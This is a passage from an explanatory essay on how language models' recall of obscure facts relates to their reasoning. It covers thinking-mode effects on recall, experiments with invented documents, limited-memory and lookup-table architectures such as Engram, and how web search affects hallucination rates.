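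Li's data show how strong a correlation size could produce without any direct link between recall and reasoning. Suppose that larger models tend to do better on both, and that nothing else connects the two. The expected correlation between fact scores and reasoning scores is then

r(facts, reasoning) = r(facts, size) × r(reasoning, size)

Among the 30 models with published GPQA Diamond scores, size explains 90% of the variation in accuracy on Li's questions and 52% of the variation on GPQA, which correspond to correlations of 0.95 and 0.72. If size were the only link between the two scores, their correlation would be the product of these, about 0.69. Epoch AI found nearly the same correlation, 0.68, between different types of benchmark, though for other models and tests. A fact score could therefore predict reasoning quite well across models of all sizes and yet be useless for choosing between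 two models of the same size.

Size can't be the whole explanation, however. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the rank correlation between parameter count and the general factor was only 0.62. Even if every test followed size that closely, the formula would give correlations of about 0.38 between tests, well below the average of 0.73. Most of these models were small, with a median of 7 billion parameters, and they came from many developers. Differences in the amount and quality of training could easily have raised or lowered a model's scores on every test at once.

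Release date is another shared cause. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, so a comparison that covers a long period produces high correlations between benchmarks. A comparison of models released within the same few months is more informative for someone choosing between them, and those models may rank differently from one benchmark to another.

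Epoch AI suggests that the general factor could be "deep", meaning that one ability improves performance on everything, or "contingent", meaning that abilities are separate and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. As evidence for the contingent explanation, Epoch AI cites a weaker second pattern in its data. Claude models did better than expected from their general level on tasks such as operating a computer, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding and agents.

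Recall of obscure facts fits the contingent explanation better than the deep one. At a given model size, the changes that raised GPQA scores barely improved recall. Recall and GPQA scores mostly improve together when a developer builds a larger model.

This makes a fact score a poor guide to ability across model generations. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025 without a thinking mode, scored 77.2% on Li's questions, while the much newer reasoning models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.3% and 61.9%. Part of GPT-4.1's lead comes from its readiness to guess, but an older model could outscore newer ones even if all models guessed equally often, because the trend at fixed size is flat.

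### General knowledge in human intelligence tests

Intelligence tests for people include questions on vocabulary and general knowledge, which may make a link between knowledge and ability seem likely in models too. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others. According to Patrick Kyllonen, writing for the OECD, a general factor explains 30% to 70% of the variation among people, depending on the study. Psychologists distinguish fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which draws on acquired knowledge.

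A knowledge question can be informative about a person because people can't memorize everything they come across. Among people with similar schooling and interests, those who understand more of what they read will probably remember more of it. These questions work best when most people have had a chance to learn the answer. A test on the founding years of Colombian towns would mainly identify people who came from the region or had studied its history.

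Language models differ from one another in ways that people don't. One model may have a thousand times as many parameters as another and have trained on far more text. Kearns points out that human populations have nothing comparable to the laws that relate a model's performance to its size. A developer can increase a model's store of facts by making it larger, which isn't possible with a person. So the relation between knowledge and reasoning in people is weak evidence for a similar relation in models, even though the correlations among test scores look similar.

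Ilić and Gignac found that the average correlation among their tests was higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people, but they note that their tests covered a narrower range of abilities and included no spatial tasks. They leave open whether the general factor in models reflects intelligence or achievement, by which they mean expertise built up through training.

Some proposals for measuring AI nevertheless borrow the structure of human tests. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, and others proposed defining artificial general intelligence as AI with the cognitive range of a well-educated adult. Their definition divides ability into ten equally weighted components, such as reading and writing. The general knowledge component covers common sense, culture, science, social science and history, which is much closer to Karpathy's "basic curriculum" than to SimpleQA.

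## What happens when models reason about fact questions and about invented facts

A model cannot work out the year 1816 from the name Motavita by reasoning. Yet thinking mode raised scores on fact questions in several experiments, which suggests that these scores measure more than what a model has stored. Other researchers have studied whether stored facts, in turn, help a model reason about a document it is given.

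### Thinking raises fact scores

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that let users switch thinking on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Qwen3-32B. A model has the same parameters in both settings, so a difference in score must come from how it uses them. The models answered two sets of 1,000 questions without search. One set was SimpleQA Verified. The other came from EntityQuestions, a collection with questions such as who wrote a certain book or which music label represents a certain artist.

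The researchers drew 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n answers are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For a question with 3 correct answers out of 100, pass@1 is 3% and pass@10 is 27%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At high values of k, the measure shows whether the model can produce the correct answer at all, even if it rarely does.

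Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. The improvement often grew as k increased, and at some values of k thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA Verified. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking lets models recall facts they could hardly recall without it.

Varied guessing can also raise pass@k when k is large. A model that guessed evenly among 379 possible founding years would guess 1816 at least once in 100 tries about 23% of the time. If thinking only made a model's guesses more varied, pass@100 would rise without any improvement in recall. But varied guessing wouldn't raise pass@1, which also improved, and the EntityQuestions set includes only question types with many possible answers, which makes lucky guesses less likely.

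Thinking might also help because some questions need several steps, like the one about the age gap between George Frederic Watts and Ellen Terry. But 903 of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified need only one step, and thinking didn't clearly help more with the other 97. Those 97 questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

### Filler text and related facts

To test whether the content of the thinking text matters, Gekhman and colleagues replaced it with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text, and then had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer. With this filler, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With real thinking, accuracy was 27.9% on the 975 SimpleQA Verified questions for which the researchers calculated it, so the filler produced most of the gain in single-attempt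 accuracy.

Filler can help because a model processes each token in a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before an immediate answer. Each extra token adds another pass through the layers, and later tokens can use the results. Asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, after a long stretch of filler. It was still wrong after a single "Let me think." Across all the questions, one repetition helped less than many, so the improvement didn't come just from switching to thinking mode.

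On SimpleQA Verified, more filler improved performance up to about 2,000 tokens, after which performance declined. Filler also never fully matched real thinking over the whole range of k, which suggests that the content of the thinking matters too.

In the real thinking text, the model rarely derived an answer. It often listed candidate answers, planned a search it couldn't run, or stated related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts, removed any that repeated the question or revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k and worked much better than filler of the same length. The researchers call the effect factual priming.

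The paper's example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, the model answered Jitari Malla. Given the list of earlier kings from its own thinking text, it correctly answered Birendra. Given filler text of the same length, it named the seventh king. The list also rules out nine wrong answers, so the example involves some elimination as well as recall, but it still shows how stored facts can help a model recall related ones. A developer who removed facts about the first nine kings to save space might make the tenth harder to recall.

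### When thinking leads a model astray

A model may recall false facts while thinking. Gekhman and colleagues used a search engine to check the facts in thinking texts. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the recalled facts were correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could cause both kinds of error, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. They plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them and fitted a line, which would have a slope of 1 if false facts made no difference. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. Some of the accuracy figures come from as few as ten answers, and random error in them would by itself pull the slope below 1, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Planting false facts in the thinking text would be a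 more direct test.

Thinking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes TriviaQA questions that Qwen3 models answered correctly without thinking and incorrectly with it. The thinking texts suggest that the models often had the right fact but then abandoned it.

### Facts that models store but can't recall

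In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it stores but can't recall. They wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without.

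To test whether a model had encoded a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia article up to just before the answer. With thinking switched off, the model either completed the sentence or answered a question about the missing part. If more than half of its gradable answers on either task were correct, the researchers counted the fact as encoded.

The standard for knowing a fact was stricter. The model had to answer four questions without the article and again get more than half of its gradable answers right on each. Two questions followed the direction of the original text, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

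The table shows the results for four of the models, as percentages of all the facts. It leaves out the few facts that models worked out without having encoded them.

| Model | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Neither encoded nor known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | about 4 |
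| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | about 1 |

GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%, but without thinking they failed to recall about a third and a quarter of them, respectively. With thinking, GPT-5 recalled 64% of the facts it had missed and Gemini 3 Pro 58%, and the range across the models trained to think was 40–65%. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a later summary of the research, reports a recovery rate of only 5–15% for facts that a model had not encoded. This difference suggests that thinking mostly helps models retrieve facts they have stored, rather than infer them from other information.

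The results also show that a fact's popularity affected GPT-5's recall more than its encoding. The model had encoded 98.4% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 90.7% from the least-viewed fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it recalled 77.8% of the popular ones and 52.9% of the rare ones without thinking. Thinking cut this recall gap from about 25 points to 14.5.

Reversed questions show a similar gap. GPT-5 answered them correctly for 74% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 83% for questions in the original direction. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were slightly easier. Lu and colleagues found that models stored the two directions of a fact as if they were unrelated, which would mean that a reversed question tests whether the model stored that direction. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model that recognizes the answer must have stored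 the link but failed to recall it. However, a model can also answer multiple-choice questions by eliminating implausible options, so recognizing the answer is only partial evidence that it stored the link.

Two features of the method make the gap between encoding and recall look large. First, a model can guess some facts from clues in the article, such as when a town was founded if the article mentions that its first church opened in 1820. The researchers tried to exclude such facts, but some of what they count as encoding may still be inference. Second, they count a fact as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions. GPT-5 met that standard without thinking for 65% of the facts it had encoded, well below its 83% on questions in the original direction. A benchmark like SimpleQA, which tests each fact in only one direction, would record fewer recall failures.

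### Why the gain is smaller for obscure facts

Li ran a similar comparison with the questions he used to estimate model sizes, and found a much smaller effect. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* includes 30 pairs of results, each comparing a model with and without thinking. Thinking raised the score in 18 pairs, and the average gain was 2.3 percentage points. It helped most in the third and fourth of the seven tiers of obscurity and not at all in the seventh.

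Both studies tested GPT-5. Thinking raised the share of Calderon and colleagues' facts that it knew from about 62% to 84%, but raised its score on Li's questions only from 75.8% to 76.5%.

Part of the explanation is probably that thinking can recover only facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly. If E is the percentage of facts encoded, D the percentage recalled directly and R the share of the remainder that thinking recovers, then

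gain = (E − D) × R

Thinking can recover little for very easy facts, because D is almost as high as E, or for very obscure facts, because E itself is low. Suppose that thinking recovers half of the facts a model has encoded but can't recall directly. If the model has encoded 99% of the easiest facts and recalls 97% directly, it gains one point. If it has encoded 80% of the moderately obscure facts and recalls 50%, it gains 15 points. If it has encoded 12% of the most obscure facts and recalls 8%, it gains two. This matches the pattern across Li's tiers, where the gain is largest in the middle.

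Calderon and colleagues' facts also come from Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to include in training data. GPT-5 mini had encoded about 83% of them but answered only 16% of the questions in the harder FACTS Parametric test. The finding that leading models have encoded over 95% of facts therefore doesn't apply to obscure facts in general.

Li's scoring also understates the gain from thinking, because thinking makes some models abstain more often and Li gives no credit for abstaining. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11 points lower with thinking, which Li attributes largely to more frequent refusals. Calderon and colleagues exclude abstentions from their calculation. The two studies may also have differed in how completely they switched thinking off.

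None of this shows that models lack the facts in Li's seventh tier. His questions don't supply the original article, so a model could have stored a fact that it can't recall even with thinking. Running Calderon and colleagues' encoding test on the most obscure facts would help determine how many of them models haven't stored.

A fact score depends on recall as well as storage, so developers can raise it without storing more facts. Thinking raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on Li's questions by 17.3 points. By his formula, a model without thinking would have to be about twelve times larger to gain as much. The average gain from thinking was 2.3 points, which corresponds to a model only 40% larger. Part of the pressure that fact benchmarks put on developers is therefore to improve recall, which need not take capacity away from reasoning.

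But a model that writes 2,000 tokens of thinking to recall a fact does more computation than it would need to read a 1,000-token search result. Storing the fact then loses the advantage over lookup that it has when the model can answer immediately.

### Replacing real names with invented ones

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored facts help a model reason when a document already contains everything it needs. They took the introductions of 100 documents, mostly about famous subjects such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten invented versions of each document by replacing the names, numbers and dates. A model that relied on its memory of the real subject would do worse on these versions.

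The replacements followed rules that kept each document consistent. If the original said that nine injured and five dead made 14 casualties, the new numbers also had to add up. Events stayed in the same order, and new numbers stayed close to the old ones to avoid implausible values, such as a person living to 800. An AI model drafted the names and the annotations, and 15 people checked and corrected the annotations in about 200 hours of work.

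In one invented document, a place called Velanthor is liberated in 1938, and a body called the Sovereign Pact Stability Council forms in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events. A model needs only the document and subtraction to find the answer, 11.

All nine models did worse on the invented versions, with drops of 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points over all 12 questions per document. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the test, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so it made nearly 1.8 times as many errors. The largest drop in any category was 15.7 points, for the small model OLMo 3 7B Instruct on questions that require inference other than arithmetic or working with dates.

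The difference between real and invented documents remained in a model trained to write out its reasoning. OLMo 3 7B Think scored 15.0 points higher than the Instruct version on reasoning questions about the real documents, which covered familiar material, and 12.6 points higher on those about the invented ones.

### Did the models repeat what they remembered?

On the invented versions, a model could skip the reasoning and give the answer it remembers about the real subject, which would be wrong. Tighidet and colleagues found that this was rare, with rates of 1.0% to 3.2% on reasoning questions.

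Unfamiliar names might have failed to trigger the memory, so the researchers ran another test that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rates for four models were still only 2.0% to 3.2%. These rates are averages over all questions, and a question that a model always answered correctly counts as zero, so remembered answers can make up a considerably larger share of the wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 2.8% over 300 questions with ten versions each, and gave 307 wrong answers. Up to about 28% of those could have been remembered answers, depending on how the errors were spread over the questions, so most must have had another cause.

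There is slight evidence that memory gets in the way, as Karpathy suspects. When the researchers replaced only some of the names and numbers, so that a document mixed real and invented information, six of seven models did worst with 50% to 80% replaced. Their scores were only 0.4 to 0.9 points higher when everything was invented, a difference that could be chance.

### What else could explain the drop

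The results for different kinds of question suggest that much of the drop has little to do with reasoning. In some questions, the correct answer changed along with the names and numbers, while in others it stayed the same and everything around it changed. The table shows the average drops across the nine models, in percentage points.

| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need reasoning | 7.2 | 2.1 |
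| Questions whose answer the document states | 5.5 | 1.5 |

When the answer changed, models' scores fell almost as much on questions that only required finding a statement in the document as on those that required reasoning. If familiar facts mainly helped models reason, scores should have fallen much more on the reasoning questions. Whether the answer changed made a bigger difference, but the two columns contain different questions, which may explain some of that difference.

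One possible explanation is that unfamiliar names are harder to handle. A model has seen "Neil Armstrong" many times and can reproduce the name easily, but it has to copy an invented one such as "Tarvien Molquesp" piece by piece from the document. Real names also carry information that helps a reader keep track of a text. Someone who knows that Armstrong was an astronaut is less likely to confuse him with an engineer in the same paragraph. Replacing numbers at random may also make the arithmetic harder, because real documents often contain round figures.

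Tighidet and colleagues changed names and numbers separately on questions whose answers stayed the same. New names alone lowered OLMo 3 7B Instruct's score by 3.8 points, and new numbers and dates alone lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's by 4.5. Neither change had a clear effect on OLMo 3 7B Think. They also checked whether that model lost more on documents whose real names were common in its training data, as one would expect if repeated exposure caused the advantage. They found no clear relationship, so the cause of the drop is still uncertain.

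### What invented facts say about obscure ones

The fourth premise of the argument against storing obscure facts is that reasoning doesn't depend on having them stored. In MemoReason, every model did better when it had stored facts about the subject, much as Gu and colleagues' nanochat models did. At first sight, this seems to be evidence against the premise.

But most of MemoReason's documents cover famous subjects such as the Apollo programme, which would belong in Karpathy's "basic curriculum" and which no one proposes to leave out. To a model that has stored nothing about Motavita, the town is much like an invented subject such as Velanthor. The invented versions therefore give a rough idea of how well a model without obscure facts would reason once a search had supplied them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 92.3% of the questions about invented versions correctly, and its loss of 3.4 points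 is an estimate of how much familiarity with the subject helps. Storing facts about Motavita would probably help a model less than that, since it would never know the town as well as it knows the Apollo programme.

This supports the narrow version of the premise, that a model can do without any particular obscure fact if it has the relevant document. It doesn't answer Mowshowitz's broader objection that thinking draws on a large store of knowledge. While reading about Velanthor, all nine models still knew what a liberation and a council are and roughly how long governments take to form. The questions also came with the right document, so the models never had to search for it.

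## Models built to hold fewer facts or to look them up

A model that stores few facts has to look up the ones it lacks, either on the web or in a purpose-built memory. Several such models and memories now exist, so the argument for leaving out obscure facts no longer depends only on experiments that damage or retrain ordinary models.

### Small models that reason well and recall little

Van der Giessen cites Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, as good at mathematics and bad at trivia. Microsoft trained it heavily on synthetic, textbook-style text. He writes that this balance of skills used to look like a limitation of synthetic data but now looks like the goal.

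Phi-4's results can't establish that knowing less trivia made it better at mathematics. Textbook-style writing contains many explanations and few details such as founding dates, so training on it would produce strong mathematics and weak factual recall even if neither affected the other. The same problem arises in comparing any two models that differ in their training text as well as in what they remember.

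OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025) did badly on AA-Omniscience because it guessed so much. Böckling and colleagues' geography questions are therefore a better measure of what it knew. Its score on those questions rose from 12.4% to 51.0% when the prompt supplied the facts, so it could reason about many places it knew little about. But with roughly 120 billion parameters, it is far larger than the cognitive core Karpathy has in mind.

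Alibaba's small Qwen3.5 models are closer to that size. According to van der Giessen, the version with 9 billion parameters scores about twice as high as the next best model under 10 billion on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and it fits into 6 gigabytes of graphics memory once quantized. On AA-Omniscience, the versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters have hallucination rates of 80% to 82%. He sees this as a consequence of trading knowledge for reasoning.

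The hallucination rate is a poor measure of how many false answers a model gives, because it leaves out the questions the model got right. It mainly reflects how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, and even Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of 72.6%. The small models give many more false answers because they know far less and so guess more often. A model that knew 10% of the answers and had a hallucination rate of 81% would give about 73 false answers per 100 questions, compared with 24 for Fable 5.1.

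Poor recall in a small model isn't evidence of a trade-off either, since any model of that size recalls little. By Li's formula, a typical model with 9 billion parameters scores only 39% on his questions. The small models support premise 4, that reasoning doesn't depend on having obscure facts stored. They don't settle premise 1, because nobody has shown that these models would reason worse if their training text had included more trivia.

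### Teaching a model to look facts up

A more direct approach is to keep a model from memorizing facts during training. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) did this by supplying each fact in the training text before the model has to predict it. A LessWrong reader had earlier suggested a similar method. Later work calls the result a limited-memory language model.

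Their example is a sentence about Napoleon's birth in Ajaccio on August 15th, 1769. That he had a mother and was born somewhere is general knowledge, which the model should keep in its parameters. The date and the place belong in a database. The method has four steps:

1. An annotating model goes through the training text and records each specific fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, August 15th, 1769. These records form the database.
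2. The annotating model also inserts a lookup into the text just before each fact. After "Napoleon was born on" comes a query for Napoleon's birth date, then the value from the database, and then the date as the original sentence gave it.
3. The new model trains on this text in the usual way, except that the training procedure ignores its errors on the inserted value. It therefore gets no reward for memorizing the date, which it can copy from the value a few words earlier. It does have to learn to write the query.
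4. In use, the model writes a query when it reaches a point where a fact belongs. A separate program compares the query with the database entries by meaning and inserts the value of the closest one, or the word "unknown" if none is similar enough. The model then carries on writing.

GPT-4o annotated the first 1,000 documents, and a smaller model trained on those annotations annotated the rest. This produced 54.6 million facts from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

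Zhao and colleagues then compared their models with ordinary ones of the same size, trained on the same text. At 382 million parameters, the ordinary model completed 52.0% of a set of factual statements. The limited-memory model completed 58.1% with its database and 38.5% without it, so it had memorized less than the ordinary model but still a substantial amount. A reference source supported 31.9% of the claims in biographies written by the limited-memory model, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary model and 34.0% for Llama 2, which has about 18 times as many parameters.

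This design can store only facts that fit the pattern of entity, relation and value, and the model uses tokens to write each query. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations. (This is Yair Feldman, not the Feldman who proved the theorem about memorizing rare examples.) The model produces a single special token, and its internal state at that moment is the query. A program then inserts the best-matching snippet of text in the form it had in the source.

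A version with 360 million parameters and a database of about 240 million Wikipedia snippets scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 1.3%. Feldman and colleagues note that 21.7% is about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. However, the models on that leaderboard had to answer without tools.

With the database switched off, the score fell to 0.5%. A strict closed-book test would rank this model below its ordinary counterpart, although the ranking would reverse with the database attached. A developer who cared only about closed-book scores would therefore reject the design, which is a small but clear case of the bad incentive in premise 5.

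### Keeping facts in parameters that a model fetches

A model can also store facts in parameters that it uses only when they are relevant. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this twice to make four levels. In their main experiments, each group at the three broadest levels has its own block of parameters. Training on a document updates only the main model and the blocks for that document's topics. For each question, a program finds the closest topics and attaches their blocks to the main model.

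The Apple researchers expected this to protect rare facts. In an ordinary model, every document changes the same parameters, so text about football can overwrite what the model learned about chemistry. A block that changes only in response to chemistry text is less likely to lose those facts. The results on atomic numbers fit this explanation. For the elements that appear least often in the training text, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right, compared with 83% for a model with topic blocks that made it about a tenth larger.

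The Apple design reduces the computation and fast memory a model needs, because the full bank of blocks can stay on a slower disk until a topic comes up. That would help people who want to run a strong model at home. The design doesn't reduce the number of facts stored. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the bank has 21.1 billion parameters, 15 times as many as the model.

DeepSeek's Engram is a lookup table inside a mixture-of-experts model. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. (They are a different group from the Cheng and colleagues who built FACTS Parametric.) The paper starts from the observation that ordinary models use several layers just to recognize a name. Earlier research found that a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents only the country Wales in its first three layers and doesn't represent Diana until the sixth.

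At each position in the text, Engram uses the last two or three tokens to calculate which rows of its table to read. The rows contain numbers that the model learned in training, and a gate controls how much of them to add to the model's calculation. If a row doesn't fit the context, the gate adds almost nothing. The choice of rows depends only on the text, so the computer can fetch them early from ordinary memory instead of keeping them in the scarce memory of an AI chip. When Cheng and colleagues stored a table of 100 billion parameters this way, the model ran at most 2.8% more slowly.

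### Did separating memory improve reasoning?

All three groups compared their designs with baselines of equal size, but they counted size differently. Zhao and colleagues left out the database. Pouransari and colleagues counted only the parameters in use, and gave the baseline a general-purpose block as large as the topic blocks. Cheng and colleagues counted all parameters, including those in the table. They removed 17 of the 72 experts that the baseline's router chooses from and used the freed parameters for the table, so both models had 26.7 billion parameters. Both also used the same amount of computation and the same training text.

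| Design | Fact test (%) | Other test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited memory, 382 million parameters | Supported claims in biographies: 14.0 → 31.9 | Five language tests: 37.7 → 37.8 |
| Hierarchical memories, 1.4 billion | Seven tests of specific knowledge: 51.3 → 54.9 | Six tests of reading and common knowledge: 64.4 → 64.5 |
| Engram, 26.7 billion | TriviaQA: 48.8 → 50.7 | BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks: 50.9 → 55.9 |

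The limited-memory result shows no harm from leaving facts out, but it is a weak test of whether doing so helps. Random guessing would score 30.7% on those five language tests, so the ordinary model was only seven points above chance, and none of the tests required long reasoning. Pouransari and colleagues leave improvements in reasoning to future work. They report one hint that moving rare facts elsewhere frees capacity. A model with 410 million parameters that had trained alongside the memory bank scored 55.5% on the tests of reading and common knowledge with only the general-purpose block attached. An ordinary model trained on the same amount of text scored 53.2%. But the block made the first model about 12% larger, which could account for some of the gap.

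Engram is the only one of the three with clear gains in reasoning. It beat the baseline on all 27 benchmarks, including mathematics (from 28.3% to 30.7% on MATH) and coding (from 37.8% to 40.8% on HumanEval). On PopQA, a test about obscure subjects, it gained only 0.2 points. Cheng and colleagues argue that the lookup table handles the routine recognition of names and phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning. As evidence, they found that the representations in Engram's fifth layer most resemble those in about the twelfth layer of the baseline.

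The scarce resource here was computation, not room for facts, so this result does not confirm premise 1. The Engram model had as many parameters as the baseline and recalled slightly more facts. Its table's gate opens most for familiar sequences such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way", so the table relieved the model of routine phrases rather than trivia. Those phrases would remain in the training text even if a developer filtered out obscure facts such as Colombian founding dates. The best evidence that separate memory helps reasoning therefore supports storing routine material where it takes little computation to retrieve, but not discarding obscure facts.

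A table can't replace the rest of the model. Cheng and colleagues got the best predictions when they gave the table 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token, and its advantage had disappeared by about 60%. Van der Giessen describes expert layers as mostly fact storage that developers could strip out. If these layers only stored facts, one might expect a table to take over more of their work, although a table indexed by two or three tokens may be a worse place to keep facts.

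Enlarging the table from 5.7 to 18.5 billion parameters, without removing any more experts, raised the PopQA score from 19.4% to 21.2% and the BIG-Bench Hard score from 55.9% to 57.5%. The HumanEval coding score fell back to 38.4%, and the MATH score hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the larger model needed more training.

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the smaller table in a trained model. The model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its reading comprehension scores. Most of the experiments that removed weights also damaged factual recall more than reading comprehension. They caution that the model had never run without the table during training. The drop on TriviaQA therefore doesn't mean that the table held 71% of the facts, because the remaining layers may have held facts that the model could no longer retrieve.

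Developers have already put this kind of memory into much larger models. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables, which take up roughly 196 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. *NGM* (2026) describes a similar lookup in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. DeepSeek, at least, has responded to the cost of memory by making storage cheaper rather than storing less.

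### How far search raises fact scores

Most users encounter a simpler form of lookup, an ordinary model connected to a search engine. Search nearly solves the problem of answering short questions with a single answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites SimpleQA scores of 90% for a search version of GPT-4o and 95.1% for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. These scores have little room to rise, since some of the benchmark's official answers are faulty.

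Search also narrows the gap between models that recall many facts and models that recall few, as the FACTS results for GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 suggested. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 30.6% on the FACTS questions that models answer from memory, about 46 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. On the separate search test, Claude Opus 4.5 gets 73.2%, about 11 points behind.

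Longer answers about well-documented subjects show a similar benefit. OpenAI measured hallucination rates of 0.6% to 5.7% with browsing on, across five models that included the very small gpt-5-thinking-nano. Rates reached 37.7% with browsing off, but those results include two additional models, which may explain some of the difference.

HalluHard is much harder. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model continues each conversation with two follow-up questions. The tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims. A judging program reads the source, including the full text of PDFs, and counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, where citations are rare, the program checks for nonexistent packages and functions and scores each answer as a whole instead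 of claim by claim.

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search. These are their hallucination rates, in per cent:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
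| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search cut the average rate by half for Opus 4.5 and by less than a third for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly for Opus 4.5 on coding and for GPT-5.2 on legal cases, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

The hallucination rates without search overstate how often the models make false claims, because a true claim with the wrong source also counts as a hallucination. Without search, a model has to recall the source as well as the claim, so part of the improvement from search comes from more accurate citations.

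Most of the remaining errors are claims that the cited source doesn't support. On research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of the claims. For Opus 4.5, that figure was 29.5%. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model may therefore have the title and summary of the right paper but make up the details. SimpleQA rarely reveals this weakness because its answers are short and usually appear directly on a web page. Gao and colleagues' questions about American counties revealed a related weakness, the patchy coverage of local sources.

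### What a lookup costs

Retrieved text adds computation because the model has to read it. Pouransari and colleagues compared their topic blocks with a standard system that finds relevant passages and puts them in front of the question. Computation per question rose to 1.7 times its normal level with passages from Wikipedia and 2.3 times with passages from a large web collection. Both figures are close to the doubling expected when the retrieved text is about as long as everything else the model reads and writes. The topic blocks raised computation to 1.1 times the normal level. On one AI chip, a 40-token answer from the 1.4-billion-parameter model took 1.07 seconds with blocks fetched from ordinary memory and 1.02 seconds without them.

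The topic blocks also improved answers more than retrieved passages did. They raised that model's average on the specific-knowledge tests from 46.9% to 52.4%. Wikipedia passages raised it to 49.2%, and passages from the web collection lowered it to 46.1%. None of these small models had been trained to use retrieved passages, so a modern chat model would probably gain more from them. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone for a model with 410 million parameters, which scored 44.5% with topic blocks, 41.6% with Wikipedia passages and 45.7% with both.

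Checking ten answers with about 120 claims between them cost HalluHard's judging program around $0.11 in web search fees, or a little over one cent per answer. At that price, a company that answered a hundred billion queries a year and checked every answer this thoroughly would pay about $1.1 billion in search fees, plus the cost of having a model read the results. Most queries don't need a dozen checks, so the company would have a strong reason to search only when necessary.

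### Knowing when to look something up

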